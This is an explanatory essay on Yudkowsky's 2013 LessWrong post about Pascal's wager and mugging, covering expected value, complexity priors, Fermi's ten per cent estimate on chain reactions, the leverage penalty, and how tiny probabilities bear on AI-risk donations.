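# Yudkowsky's "Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager Is Even Worse" and the dispute over tiny probabilities in AI risk

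## Pascal's wager, Pascal's mugging and what the 2013 essay claims

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, posted the essay *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* on the web forum LessWrong on 18 April 2013. It discusses how to reason about events that seem very unlikely but would matter enormously, such as human extinction. Yudkowsky rejects multiplying a tiny probability by a huge payoff and acting on the product. He also criticizes the habits of thought that lead people to assign tiny probabilities to dangers that are quite likely.

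In 2013 Yudkowsky worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit he had co-founded, recently renamed from the Singularity Institute. Its researchers studied mathematical problems they thought had to be solved before anyone could build what Yudkowsky called Friendly AI, meaning advanced AI that reliably acts for human good. In the essay he mentions one of these problems, the "Löbian obstacle". A theorem of the logician Martin Löb implies that a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true, which makes it hard for an AI that works by proof to trust a rewritten version of itself.

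He also had a large readership. According to the EA Forum's article on LessWrong, he and the economist Robin Hanson were the main authors of the blog Overcoming Bias from November 2006, and he founded LessWrong in March 2009 with his posts from that blog as its first content. By the spring of 2013, LessWrong users were arguing over whether donating to MIRI was a Pascalian gamble, partly because Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell had criticised MIRI the year before.

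### Expected value and the wager

The expected value of a choice is the sum of its possible outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket that pays $100 with a probability of 5 per cent and otherwise pays nothing has an expected value of 0.05 × $100 + 0.95 × $0, or $5. A ticket that pays $10 million with a probability of one in a million has an expected value of $10, twice as much, although its buyer will almost certainly get nothing. Decision theorists usually replace money with utility, a number for how much a person values an outcome, and speak of expected utility.

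Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, applied this kind of reasoning to religion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* explains his argument that we cannot know whether God exists but must bet one way or the other, so we should consider what we stand to win or lose. A believer wins an infinite reward if God exists and gives up something finite if not. Infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so belief has the higher expected value however unlikely it is that God exists. The encyclopedia quotes Ian Hacking, who called the argument "the first well-understood contribution to decision theory".

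Some philosophers object to Pascal's wager on the ground that a rational person need not give God's existence a positive probability. Others point to the number of possible gods. Yudkowsky's example is a "Professor God" who admits only atheists to heaven, so that the infinite reward goes to disbelief. A third objection concerns the arithmetic of infinity. In *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, Alan Hájek (2003) reads Pascal as holding that nothing could be better than salvation, so that adding to it changes nothing. But half of infinity is also infinity, so a person who tosses a coin to decide whether to believe has the same expected value as a person who simply believes. Some defenders answer that a 90 per cent chance of an infinite good is plainly better than a 10 per cent chance of it, and they change the rules of calculation to reflect this. Hájek and Elizabeth Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations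 and Explorations*, survey the difficulties with both the utilities and the probabilities, including probabilities that are extremely low, imprecise or undefined.

### The mugging

Many of these objections depend on infinity, but Yudkowsky (2007) gave a reason to think that finite stakes can also cause problems. In *Pascal's Mugging*, a post of 19 October on Overcoming Bias, he imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation, one arrow stands for exponentiation, and each further arrow repeats the operation before it. 3↑3 is 27, 3↑↑3 is 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3, which has one arrow fewer than the stranger's number, is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes.

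The puzzle comes from combining expected utility with a formal version of Occam's razor. This version measures a hypothesis by the length in bits of the shortest computer program that specifies it. Each additional bit halves the hypothesis's prior probability, meaning its probability before any evidence. A 20-bit hypothesis thus starts at 2⁻²⁰, or one in 1,048,576, and raising it to roughly even odds takes evidence that is 1,048,576 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Ordinary observation can supply evidence that strong. Anyone who flips a coin twenty times and writes down the results ends up believing in a sequence that was just as improbable beforehand.

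Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle*, which he posted on 8 May 2013, twenty days after the essay, has a version with smaller numbers, in which the stranger offers to save lives for the five dollars. Suppose he promises to save a googol lives, 10¹⁰⁰. A full specification of "I am a Matrix Lord" would be longer than the English phrase, because it would have to include the physics of the stranger's universe and the workings of his mind. If it takes more than 332 bits, the penalty for complexity offsets the promise, since 2⁻³³² is about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. At 400 bits, the expected number of lives saved is about 4 × 10⁻²¹, so the five dollars would do more good almost anywhere else.

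If the stranger instead promises a googolplex lives, which is 10 raised to the power of a googol, the hypothesis becomes only slightly more complex. His universe and mind are as complex as before, and the new number takes only a few more symbols to define. To offset the larger promise, the hypothesis would need roughly a googol bits, a hundred billion billion times the number of atoms in the observable universe. If the whole story comes to 450 bits, its prior probability is about 10⁻¹³⁵, and multiplying by that removes only 135 of the number's googol zeros.

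The size of the numbers therefore matters more than the story suggests. Prior probability shrinks exponentially with complexity, so a payoff has to grow by at least two exponentiations to more than offset the drop. Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) retold the case for a philosophy journal as a dialogue in which the mugger insists that his powers are finite and Pascal hands over his wallet. Yudkowsky thought this version missed the point, because Bostrom's mugger offers a quintillion (10¹⁸) days of happiness and Yudkowsky was willing to put the chance that a random person is a Matrix Lord below one in a quintillion.

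A commenter under *Pascal's Mugging* objected that the stranger might just as well kill the people because you paid him. Another answered that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Yudkowsky argued that infinite rewards are all the same size, so in Pascal's original wager it is easy to say that the rival gods cancel out. With a finite number of lives, the killings would have to be exactly as likely if you pay as if you refuse, because any difference, multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3, outweighs everything else a person could care about.

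Sending the stranger away doesn't help much, because a reasoner who weighs every hypothesis will weigh stories like his whether or not anybody tells them. Suppose, for example, that the nth hypothesis has a prior probability of 2⁻ⁿ and a payoff of 3ⁿ. The contributions to expected utility are then 1.5, 2.25, 3.375 and so on, and the sum grows without limit. Ordinary prediction avoids this problem because no hypothesis can assign an observation a probability above 1, so the complex hypotheses contribute less and less. Utility has no such upper limit unless someone imposes one. If the sum has no limit, the reasoner cannot rank one action above another, which is a much bigger problem than losing five dollars.

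Yudkowsky never recommended paying the mugger. In 2007 he wrote that he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than hand over the money. He worried about an AI programmed to follow the two rules exactly, because it would lack the human instinct to laugh the mugger off. He had no satisfactory solution then. By May 2013 his best candidate was a prior that combines the complexity penalty with a leverage penalty. The leverage penalty lowers a claim's prior probability in proportion to the number of people you could affect if the claim were true. He still found the results odd.

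### Large stakes and small probabilities

Yudkowsky thus distinguishes the mugging, an open problem in the theory of priors and utilities that can stump someone who has made no mistake, from the wager, which is a bad argument. Two people who disagree over whether some catastrophe has a probability of one in ten or one in a billion would ordinarily settle the matter by looking at evidence. If one of them replies that the stakes are so large that the difference doesn't matter, they have nothing left to discuss. In a note at the end of the 2013 essay, Yudkowsky reserves the name "Pascal's Wager" for this move, in which someone concedes that a whole plan has only a tiny chance of success and then uses the payoff to "shut down further discussion".

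This use of the name is narrower than the history supports. Pascal's argument needs only a probability above zero, and he did not concede that God was improbable. Yudkowsky judges the probability to be tiny because of his own complexity prior. His use still matches Pascal's argument on the point that matters here, since the size of the probability makes no difference to Pascal's conclusion.

Yudkowsky had already complained that people were applying the label to arguments that lacked this feature. In *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*, posted on 18 March, Yudkowsky (2009) recalled saying at a lunch that humanity might have an infinite future if present physics turned out to be mistaken, and that losing such a future would outweigh every finite error. Someone asked whether this wasn't a form of Pascal's wager. He had heard the same response to cryonics, the practice of preserving people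 at very low temperatures after death in the hope of reviving them with later technology. As he reconstructs the reasoning, the listener starts from the large payoff of cryonics, infers that the case for it would hold even if the probability were tiny, slides from there to believing that the probability *is* tiny, and stops thinking about it.

It is a fallacy to treat a large payoff as evidence that a probability is small, though it isn't evidence that the probability is large either. Yudkowsky says Pascal's original wager fails because the probability of the Christian God is tiny and equally improbable gods offer the opposite payoff for the same act. A critic who likens cryonics to the wager would have to show that something similar is true of cryonics. Yudkowsky thought it was not, because revival seemed to him the default extrapolation from known neuroscience, and bad outcomes, such as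 waking in a dystopia and not being allowed to die, seemed much less likely than good ones.

The logical point holds whatever one thinks of cryonics, but it does not establish how likely cryonics is to work. One commenter under the 2013 essay had signed up for cryonics after multiplying four estimates: 0.95 that preserving the brain's information preserves the mind, 0.8 that freezing keeps the information intact, 0.3 that someone develops the means of recovery, and 0.2 that the body stays frozen and someone chooses to revive it. The product is a little under 5 per cent. A graduate student in plant biology replied that the mind probably depends on the states of proteins inside cells and that freezing would disrupt them, which would make the 0.8 far too high. Either of them could be wrong, but they were disagreeing about evidence, and a Pascalian argument does not allow for such disagreement.

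Like "Pascal's wager", "Pascal's mugging" came to be used loosely. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky complained that people now used his phrase whenever a charity's description of very high stakes made them feel mugged, regardless of whether the charity's chances were low. He wrote that this made him regret inventing the term. The loose usage was still common enough in September 2015 that a LessWrong post, *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, opened by setting aside the "bastardized version" of the mugging, which applies the name to any argument from low probabilities and huge stakes.

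Yudkowsky also had a technical reason for the complaint. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, and a payoff that fits inside it is far too small to cause the runaway sums of the googolplex case. He is right about the sums, but a payoff of 10⁸⁰ lives still far outweighs a probability of one in 10³⁰, so a person who maximises expected value can end up pursuing remote chances even without a Matrix Lord's offer. For stakes of that size, Yudkowsky needed a practical rule as well as a mathematical distinction, and the April essay contains one.

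### The two claims

The rule is that people should not choose large projects by multiplying a tiny chance of success by a huge payoff. Yudkowsky says that somebody who plans their life around a 1 in 10,000 chance of an enormous gain will almost certainly fail in practice. He adds that people who work on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future) don't need such gambles. He expects molecular nanotechnology, advanced biotechnology and several forms of AI, among other developments, so anyone who finds only a tiny chance of making a difference in one place should expect to find a middling chance somewhere else. The rule applies to the whole effort's chance of success. A single donation to a large project always changes the odds very little, and he does not count that as Pascal's wager.

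Yudkowsky gives no probability in the essay for an AI catastrophe or for the success of work on Friendly AI, which he calls "in blatant need" of doing. Nor does he give evidence there that the work's chances of success are better than tiny.

He also claims that people who accept the rule must give up the ingenious arguments that make real dangers look improbable. One is to list every step that has to happen before a disaster but none of the alternative routes to it. Another is to class the person who raises the alarm with all the cranks who ever thought the fate of the world depended on them. His main historical example is the physicist Enrico Fermi, who thought there was only a ten per cent chance that a nuclear chain reaction was possible.

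The title refers to what happens when someone follows half of this advice. Suppose a plain reading of the evidence puts the probability of some danger at 30 per cent, but a clever argument lowers the estimate to one in 100,000. A person who believes the argument but also multiplies the probability by the stakes will still do something about the danger, because the two mistakes roughly cancel. If the same person learns to disregard tiny probabilities but still believes the argument, they will do nothing.

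## Fermi's ten per cent and the invention of low probabilities

Yudkowsky takes his main historical example from Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. In January 1939 physicists in New York learned that a uranium nucleus can split in two when a neutron hits it, a process called fission. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist, saw that if each fission also released neutrons, they could split further nuclei in a chain reaction. If every fission caused two more, the tenth round would produce about a thousand fissions and the twentieth about a million, and a lump of uranium might become a bomb. Szilard wanted to keep the subject secret from Germany, and he asked Isidor Rabi, a physics professor at Columbia, to raise this with Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist there.

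Fermi said "Nuts!" Szilard and Rabi went to his office to ask why, and he told them there was a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons and that a chain reaction could follow. Rabi asked what he meant by remote. Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent was not remote "if it means that we may die of it", and that he would get excited if a doctor gave him the same odds of dying of pneumonia.

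The dialogue comes from Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968), which appeared 29 years after the event. Szilard did not record any reasoning behind the ten per cent.

### Yudkowsky's reading

Yudkowsky thinks Fermi should never have given a number as low as ten per cent. He doesn't dispute Rabi's point that a ten per cent chance of a catastrophe is large enough to deserve attention. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* he calls chain reactions "the default projection from what was already known" in the 1930s. If they had turned out to be impossible, physicists would have learned some new fact about nature. He knows of no physical reason for Fermi's figure and suspects that Fermi made it up while playing the solemn doubter, though he admits he may be unkind to a famously good estimator.

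Yudkowsky also suspects that Fermi would have said one per cent if he had foreseen Rabi's reply, and one in ten thousand if he had expected an objection to one per cent. This is why Yudkowsky doesn't think the story supports multiplying probabilities by stakes. The multiplication only helps if the probability is estimated honestly, and someone who knows that an estimate of ten per cent will oblige him to act can pick a smaller one.

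Yudkowsky's warning against being "half a rationalist" applies to this imagined Fermi. With an estimate of one in ten thousand, he would still take precautions against a German atomic bomb if he multiplied that probability by the stakes, but he would stop once he learned to ignore such tiny chances. Yudkowsky doesn't recommend keeping both errors, the low estimate and the multiplication, because he thinks that is also too clever, but he thinks correcting only the multiplication is worse.

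### How an estimate gets smaller

One way to lower an estimate is to list many steps that must all happen. For an atomic bomb in 1939, the steps might be that fission releases neutrons, that it releases enough of them, that a suitable material exists in quantity, that the reaction can run fast enough to explode, that a government listens, that it pays for the work, and that the work is finished before the war ends. If each of the seven steps has a probability of 50 per cent, given the ones before it, the probability of the whole sequence is 0.5⁷, or about 0.8 per cent. At 80 per cent per step it is 0.8⁷, or about 21 per cent, so a modest-looking change in each guess makes the answer about 27 times as large.

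The list may also describe only one of several routes to the same result. If three independent routes each have a 21 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.79³, or about 51 per cent. *Technology Forecasting*, an essay on Gwern.net, likewise criticises pessimists for fixing on one scenario when a technology needs only one of many paths to work.

The step of persuading the government took several attempts. Fermi explained uranium to a Navy committee in the spring of 1939, but nothing came of it. In July Szilard asked the Navy for money, but it had none to give. He then drafted a letter to President Roosevelt for Albert Einstein to sign, and an economist, Alexander Sachs, delivered it in October. Roosevelt appointed a committee. Anyone who had considered only the chance of persuading the Navy would have underestimated the chance of persuading the government.

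Yudkowsky objects to one-sided lists, and he acknowledged in the comments that he could make cryonics look more probable by listing many separate things that might go right. A list of conditions that must all hold can also be too short. Another commenter pointed out that the cryonics estimate in the same discussion omitted the chance of dying in a way that permits good preservation.

If all the routes to a result depend on the same step, adding more routes can't make the result more probable than that step. If every route to a bomb needs fission to release enough neutrons, and the probability of that is ten per cent, then the probability of a bomb is at most ten per cent, however many routes there are. This mattered a great deal in the Fermi case.

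A forecaster can also get a low probability by choosing an unfavourable reference class, the group of similar cases whose track record supplies the estimate. Most announcements of amazing new energy sources come to nothing, and most people who think the fate of the world depends on them are wrong. Szilard belonged to both groups, but he also belonged to the much smaller group of physicists who had spent years looking for a nuclear chain reaction. Track records are a reasonable place to start, but the method includes no rule for choosing among these groups. Yudkowsky objects mainly to classes that nobody can argue their way out of, because the forecaster treats every further argument as the sort of thing a crank would say.

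A third way to invent a low probability is to demand proof that nobody could yet have. Physicists had known about fission for only a few weeks, so the lack of a demonstrated chain reaction was almost no evidence that one was impossible. Suppose that, if chain reactions were possible, there was a 1 per cent chance that someone would already have demonstrated one. Then the absence of a demonstration is 0.99 times as likely if they are possible as if they are not, and even odds that they are possible fall only to 0.99 to 1. Yudkowsky suggests that Fermi could have reasoned this way, and applies the same reasoning to molecular nanotechnology, which he expects to work because current physical models imply that it should.

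### What physicists knew in January 1939

Several commenters objected that chain reactions were not the default projection when Fermi spoke. Nobody had observed neutrons coming out of a fission. Even if some did, most nuclei that split when hit by fast neutrons, including the uranium-238 that makes up nearly all natural uranium, cannot sustain a chain reaction. The neutrons they release are too few or too slow, or the nuclei absorb them without splitting. Uranium-235 is the only naturally abundant isotope that can sustain the reaction. Its half-life is about 700 million years, which one commenter calculated is some 4,400 times that of uranium-233, another isotope that can sustain it. If uranium-235 had been much less stable, none would be left in the ground, and nobody could have built a bomb in 1945.

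Yudkowsky replied that humans don't have to rely on what happens in nature. Materials that explode easily would have done so long ago, but he argued that some of the rest should be close to exploding, and that engineers could purify and arrange them until they did. With so many elements to try, he thought one should work. His critics answered that there were only three plentiful isotopes to choose from, uranium-235, uranium-238 and thorium-232, and that the chances of fission releasing neutrons are not independent from one element to the next.

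He also argued that a lack of evidence for neutrons was not evidence against them, and that his critics were training themselves badly. Fermi had put 90 per cent on something false, and in Yudkowsky's view they were inventing reasons why that was sensible when they should have been looking for a habit of thought that would have led Fermi to the truth. This is good advice for someone reviewing their own mistakes, but it can't settle whether Fermi made one. As a commenter said, rolling two sixes doesn't show that one in 36 was an irrational estimate.

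The historian Spencer Weart reconstructed the events from letters and interviews in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), and his account supports the critics on the main point. According to Weart, Fermi quickly saw that an explosion was possible but thought a splitting nucleus was unlikely to release enough neutrons. This is a physical reason for doubt, although it does not explain why he said ten per cent and not thirty. A physicist recorded by Web of Stories, evidently Edward Teller, also recalled that at the very end of January 1939 nobody knew whether the extra neutrons existed.

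Szilard also had a physical reason. The fragments of a split uranium nucleus have more neutrons than stable nuclei with the same charge, so he expected them to release some. He was right, but the fragments could also have shed the excess through beta decay, which turns neutrons into protons instead of releasing them. Szilard's confidence was new, too. On 21 December 1938 he had written to the British Admiralty to withdraw his secret patent on the chain reaction, because he couldn't make the reaction work. He cancelled the withdrawal on 26 January 1939, after hearing about fission.

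Experiments answered the question within weeks. Szilard borrowed $2,000 to rent a gram of radium, and on 3 March he and Walter Zinn saw the neutrons in a single afternoon. Fermi's group found them with a different apparatus, and a French group published the same discovery that month. By mid-March the Columbia physicists estimated about two neutrons per fission, which according to Weart made a chain reaction look "only barely possible". With two neutrons per fission, a chain reaction needs at least half of them to split another nucleus, but many escape or are absorbed by other atoms. The true figure is about 2.5, which lowers the requirement to 40 per cent.

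So in January physicists could fairly extrapolate that fission would release some neutrons, but a chain reaction depended on a number that nobody had measured and that turned out to be close to the limit. Ten per cent may have been too low, but Yudkowsky was wrong to say there was no physical reason for doubt.

Fermi's next actions also fit poorly with the picture of a man looking for an excuse. He was preparing his own neutron experiment, and a news release of 24 February quoted him as saying that the possibility of a chain reaction was certainly present. He did resist the secrecy that Szilard wanted from him. Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility and Szilard thought it meant taking precautions. One commenter on the essay concludes that Fermi's estimate was decent and that his mistake was to act as though it were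 zero. This fits the record better than Yudkowsky's reading and is close to the lesson Rabi drew.

Yudkowsky conceded much of this within three weeks. In *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism*, a post of 8 May 2013, he wrote that every route to nuclear weapons, including the production of plutonium, may have depended on uranium-235, and that Fermi's ten per cent "may have actually been justifiable". He compared it to Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Sun, which was careful but wrong because nobody yet knew the relevant physics. He still couldn't see why Fermi chose ten per cent rather than two or fifty. But uranium-235 can't have been Fermi's reason in January, since, according to Weart, physicists didn't identify it as the isotope that matters until March. The better defence of Fermi is that nobody had yet measured how many neutrons fission releases.

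### The fifty years and the later retellings

Yudkowsky also writes in the essay that Fermi said, two years before he oversaw the first nuclear pile, that nuclear energy was fifty years off if it was possible at all. Yudkowsky noted that he was giving the date from memory, and he cited no source. He repeated the claim in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), adding that he had "neglected to keep the citation".

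The record makes the claim doubtful. The pile started up in December 1942, which would put the remark around the end of 1940. According to Weart's chronology, several groups had worked out by February 1940 that a reactor would run with a suitable material to slow the neutrons, and that spring Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon would work. Weart's closest match to the remark is from 1939, when Fermi, Niels Bohr and the French physicists thought an atomic bomb unlikely for many years, if ever. They were thinking of bombs made from tons of natural uranium, and they were right about those.

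The fifty-year figure may come from Wilbur Wright rather than Fermi. Wright said in 1908 that he had told his brother in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years, and that the two of them were flying two years later. Yudkowsky tells that story in the 2017 essay too, and both numbers match those in the Fermi story. He may have mixed the two up, though nobody has shown that he did.

In 2017 Yudkowsky described the same estimate differently, writing that Fermi "voiced 90% confidence" that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction. The arithmetic is the same, but Fermi had given the possibility one chance in ten when pressed, not announced that it was impossible, and Yudkowsky does not mention his 2013 concession in that passage. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from the online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, returns to the question of where Fermi got the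 figure. A footnote there refutes a weak defence of Fermi, that the Earth had not already exploded, but does not address the missing neutron count.

Michael Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting*, argues that a single case can't show that Fermi was badly calibrated, because things with a ten per cent chance happen one time in ten. A forecast of 50 per cent would have given the outcome five times the probability, which is some evidence against Fermi but not much. Judging him would require a fair sample of his forecasts, and writers who want to show that experts are too pessimistic tend to pick cases like this one. Aird thinks the worse failure was one of communication, because few people who hear "remote possibility" would think of ten per cent. A commenter replied that this is little comfort to the public, who usually hear only an adjective such as "remote".

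This weakens the claim that eminent scientists make up their low probabilities, for which Fermi was the essay's main evidence. It doesn't affect the logic of the half-rational mistake, which doesn't depend on a historical example.

### Planets that are in danger

Yudkowsky rejects any rule of reasoning about high-impact events that would doom the planet if the planet really were in danger. He argues that reasoning should find out which world we live in, and a rule that excludes some worlds in advance cannot do that. For instance, a person who always dismisses warnings from people who think they matter would have dismissed Szilard's both before and after 3 March.

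Taken literally, the test rejects every fallible method, because each will miss some real danger. The only rule sure to pass is to treat every alarm as true, which would waste enormous effort on false ones. Yudkowsky sees part of this problem, since he warns against panicking over every 0.01 per cent chance of something big. The test is more useful against rules under which no evidence could change the answer. A low starting estimate can pass if evidence can raise it.

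Yudkowsky thinks that one way of keeping the modest estimates while still protecting the planet, which he calls "doubly-clever", fails in practice. Everyone who seems to be in a position to prevent a disaster could accept that they are almost certainly a crank, multiply the remaining tiny chance by the size of the disaster, and act anyway. Most of them would waste their time, but planets in real trouble would on average be saved. In his view, if Szilard had really believed that chain reactions had only a tiny chance of mattering, he would have gone off to invent better refrigerators, a field in which he and Einstein already held patents. If Szilard had claimed to believe this but worked on uranium anyway, he would have been deceiving himself, and Yudkowsky does not want people who do that handling nuclear weapons.

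He offers no evidence for this psychological claim, and people sometimes work hard on projects they know are long shots. His stronger answer is that people who are right about a danger can have a way to tell themselves apart from cranks. Szilard could do so with a gram of radium and an afternoon's experiment. This answer is less reassuring when no such experiment is available, because the person who is right and the crank may then both have only arguments.

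### The leverage penalty

*Pascal's Muggle*, which Yudkowsky posted on the same day as his concession about Fermi, gives a mathematical version of a rule that no evidence can overturn. This version, called the leverage penalty, is based on a suggestion by Robin Hanson. Very few people can each be responsible for the fate of a huge number of others, because there aren't enough others. If about ten people at most can share sole responsibility for someone's fate, and about ten such decisions settle it, then the chance that a randomly chosen person holds the fate of X people is at most about 100/X.

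Yudkowsky applies this to humanity. He supposes that the reachable universe could support about 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that its future depends on the roughly 10¹¹ humans who have ever lived. The prior probability of being in such a position is then about 10⁻⁶⁸. Each bit of evidence can double the odds, and 2²²⁶ is about 10⁶⁸, so 226 bits are enough to bring the odds to about even. Yudkowsky estimates that the eyes send the brain about a megabit per second, so looking around a room on Earth easily supplies this evidence if the experience is as rare in the universe as it seems. The prior probability of being one of the perhaps 10⁴ people who make a major contribution to saving that future is lower by a further factor of 10⁷, which takes about 23 more bits to offset.

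These bits identify a person's position, but they don't show that a particular danger is real or that a project against it will work. The calculation also depends on the universe being what it appears to be. If simulations of early humans vastly outnumber the originals, for example, each person's expected influence shrinks. Yudkowsky thought it was probably a bad idea to apply the calculation to actual charities.

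With a googolplex lives at stake, the penalty makes the odds a googolplex to one against the mugger's claim, and overcoming them takes more than a googol bits of evidence. No human can receive that much, because the chance that all of a person's neurons rearranged themselves and faked the experience is always greater than one in a googolplex. In Yudkowsky's story, the mugger tears open the sky, and his victim still refuses to believe that five dollars could save so many people. Later a colleague shows the victim simple equations that explain dark energy and fit petabytes of data. The victim rejects them because they would let humanity's descendants create a googolplex people, which would give people alive today too much influence.

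The victim can avoid some of this absurdity by acting on the evidence without being convinced by it. Say the mugger offers to save N lives, and the victim starts with a probability of 1/N that the offer is genuine. The hole in the sky is at least a billion times as likely if it is, so the probability rises to 10⁹/N. Multiplying by N gives an expected billion lives saved for five dollars, however large N is. So the victim pays, though he still thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying.

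Yudkowsky found this suspicious, although he thought it less stupid than refusing to react. If he saw the hole in the sky, he would ask whether he had been wrong to assign such a tiny prior. A reasoner with limited computing power can make that mistake, and real evidence can expose it. But Yudkowsky would give nothing to a mugger who only asked him to imagine the evidence. He could not state this rule precisely, and he called the whole problem "wide-open".

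The same problem arises with less extreme probabilities. A single good experiment can overcome a prior of one in a million. But if a person discounts each new result because deluded people also believe they have results, the estimate never moves, and a prior of one in a million becomes as impossible to overcome as one in a googolplex.

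## When a chance is too small to act on

A low estimate is sometimes honest. Someone can look for alternative routes, take the evidence at face value and still conclude that a project has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of an enormous benefit. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal’s Wager is Even Worse*, Yudkowsky advises leaving such projects alone, because anyone who plans a life around one is "almost certainly doomed in practice".

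A commenter joked in reply that you might even call such a project doomed 9,999 times out of 10,000. As the joke suggests, people who multiply probabilities by payoffs already know that the project will almost certainly fail and accept this because of the payoff, so Yudkowsky needs to show some further fault in their plans. He says that this kind of cleverness never works in real life unless the person has underestimated the chance, but he gives no examples. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, a post on the blog Thing of Things, describes one way this reasoning could go wrong, the "optimizer's curse". Every estimate contains errors, so whoever picks the best-looking of many options tends to pick one whose value they have overestimated. The errors are largest for speculative projects, which therefore disappoint the most.

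Tiny chances are also common. Yudkowsky expects anyone who looks to find dozens of important things with a probability of 0.01 per cent, and panicking over each would leave no room for something likelier. A person who pursued fifty independent chances of this size would have about a 0.5 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If 10,000 people each pursued a different one, the probability that at least one person succeeded would be about 63 per cent. So the fact that each person would almost certainly fail doesn't show that a society should discourage long shots.

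A more serious problem is that a large enough payoff can keep even very strong evidence from changing the decision. Suppose 10⁴⁰ lives are at stake and a project has a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of saving them, for an expected 10³⁰ lives. New evidence then cuts the chance by a factor of ten billion. Evidence that strong would settle almost any ordinary question, but the expected number of lives saved is still 10²⁰, far more than the number of people now alive. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas note in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023) that with an infinite payoff, only definitive evidence that the reward is impossible would change the decision. If the payoff is finite, a large enough drop in probability can always change it.

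Yudkowsky's remaining argument is that some other project should offer a medium-sized chance of an equally large benefit. He had gone further in a March 2013 LessWrong comment headed *PASCAL’S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS*. He wrote that if no such project exists, you should start one or, if you can't, fund someone whose new project is not known to have such poor odds.

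This argument is compatible with maximizing expected value. If two projects protect the same future, one with a 1 in 20 chance and the other with a 1 in 10,000 chance, the likelier one is worth 500 times as much. But the argument requires that a likelier project exists and can use more help, and the essay supports this only with a list of technologies. Yudkowsky also seems to concede that a tiny reduction in existential risk would still outrank good works that do nothing for humanity's long-term future. If so, his argument depends heavily on a better option being available.

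### The figures

Yudkowsky never names a threshold. He mentions several probabilities in the essay, in the comments under it and in the March comment, and they concern different things.

| Chance | What it was about | Yudkowsky's attitude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | A huge payoff that someone plans a life around | Almost certain to fail in practice |
| 1 in 2,000 | A critic's figure for the case for MIRI | He would disown any argument that offered nothing higher |
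| 0.1% | A one-off chance | Usually fine to drop from his calculations |
| 7% | The result of a calculation in a talk on AI risk | A reasonable ground for action, as with an internet startup |
| 10% | A chance in a major strategic calculation | Much too high to drop, but an uncomfortable basis for a life |
| 10% | An asteroid that could wipe out humanity, with nobody doing anything about it | Keep working on Friendly AI and raise the alarm about the asteroid on the side |

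These figures don't give a single cut-off, since he accepts 7 per cent for a startup and hesitates to build a life around 10 per cent. The effort required explains some of the differences. He would not start a long-term project on a 1 in 2,000 chance, but he sometimes avoids doing things because of dangers that small, and avoiding something usually takes less effort. The quality of the estimate also matters to him. If astronomers had calculated the asteroid's 10 per cent precisely, he would be more tempted to group it with similar risks and work on stopping them all. If the asteroid threatened only one country, he would stay out of that country and go back to working on existential risk.

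A commenter suggested that a probability becomes Pascalian only when it is too small for anyone to estimate meaningfully. If humanity's future were safe unless a particular person won the lottery, the chance of disaster would be tiny, but anyone could calculate it from the number of tickets, so the commenter would not call worrying about it Pascalian. On this view, Yudkowsky's 1 in 10,000 is suspect because someone made it up, and a well-measured 1 in 10,000 might be fine.

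### The whole effort and a single donation

In the note at the end of the essay, Yudkowsky limits his refusal to "large-scale projects and lines of historical probability". He is judging the whole effort's chance of success, not how much one more donation would change that chance.

He had worked through an example in the March comment. A critic had accused MIRI's supporters of relying on Pascal's wager, and the discussion turned to a recorded talk. Before watching it, Yudkowsky promised to disown the talk if it gave Friendly AI no better than a 1 in 2,000 chance of saving the world. He found a slide with four estimates:

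- 80 per cent that someone eventually builds advanced AI
- 80 per cent that such an AI kills everyone if it has no safeguards
- 40 per cent that people manage to build the safeguards
- 30 per cent that current work is the reason they manage

Multiplying 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 gives about 7.7 per cent, which the slide gave as 7 per cent. Yudkowsky didn't necessarily agree with the result and thought some of the estimates were too low, but he said the probability was plainly too large to count as Pascalian.

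Suppose, for illustration, that the work costs $100 million and every dollar contributes equally. Each of a million $100 donations then adds about 0.0000077 percentage points, or 1 chance in 13 million. If every donor refused to act on so small a chance, the whole 7.7 per cent would be lost. A commenter under the essay asked whether this was a bad reason to give $100 to MIRI, and reported making the donation after getting an answer.

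The donor is still multiplying a tiny probability by a huge payoff. If 7 billion lives are at stake, which was the talk's lower bound, $100 saves about 540 lives in expectation. Yudkowsky prefers to leave out the number of lives and count only the "probability of an ok outcome". This works for a choice between two projects that protect the same future, because the payoff is the same for both and cancels out. But a donor choosing between MIRI and a malaria charity must put some value on the future.

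Critics disputed the 30 per cent figure. One argued that the calculation supports a donation only if 30 per cent is the donor's probability that humanity survives if MIRI gets the money and dies if it doesn't. He thought that probability should be very low for an organisation that had done nothing else impressive, since even ordinary startups usually fail. Yudkowsky had called 30 per cent arguably too low, because anyone who later succeeded would probably owe something to MIRI, which took up the problem when there was almost nothing anyone could do on it. He also objected that the 30 per cent was only one in a chain of probabilities.

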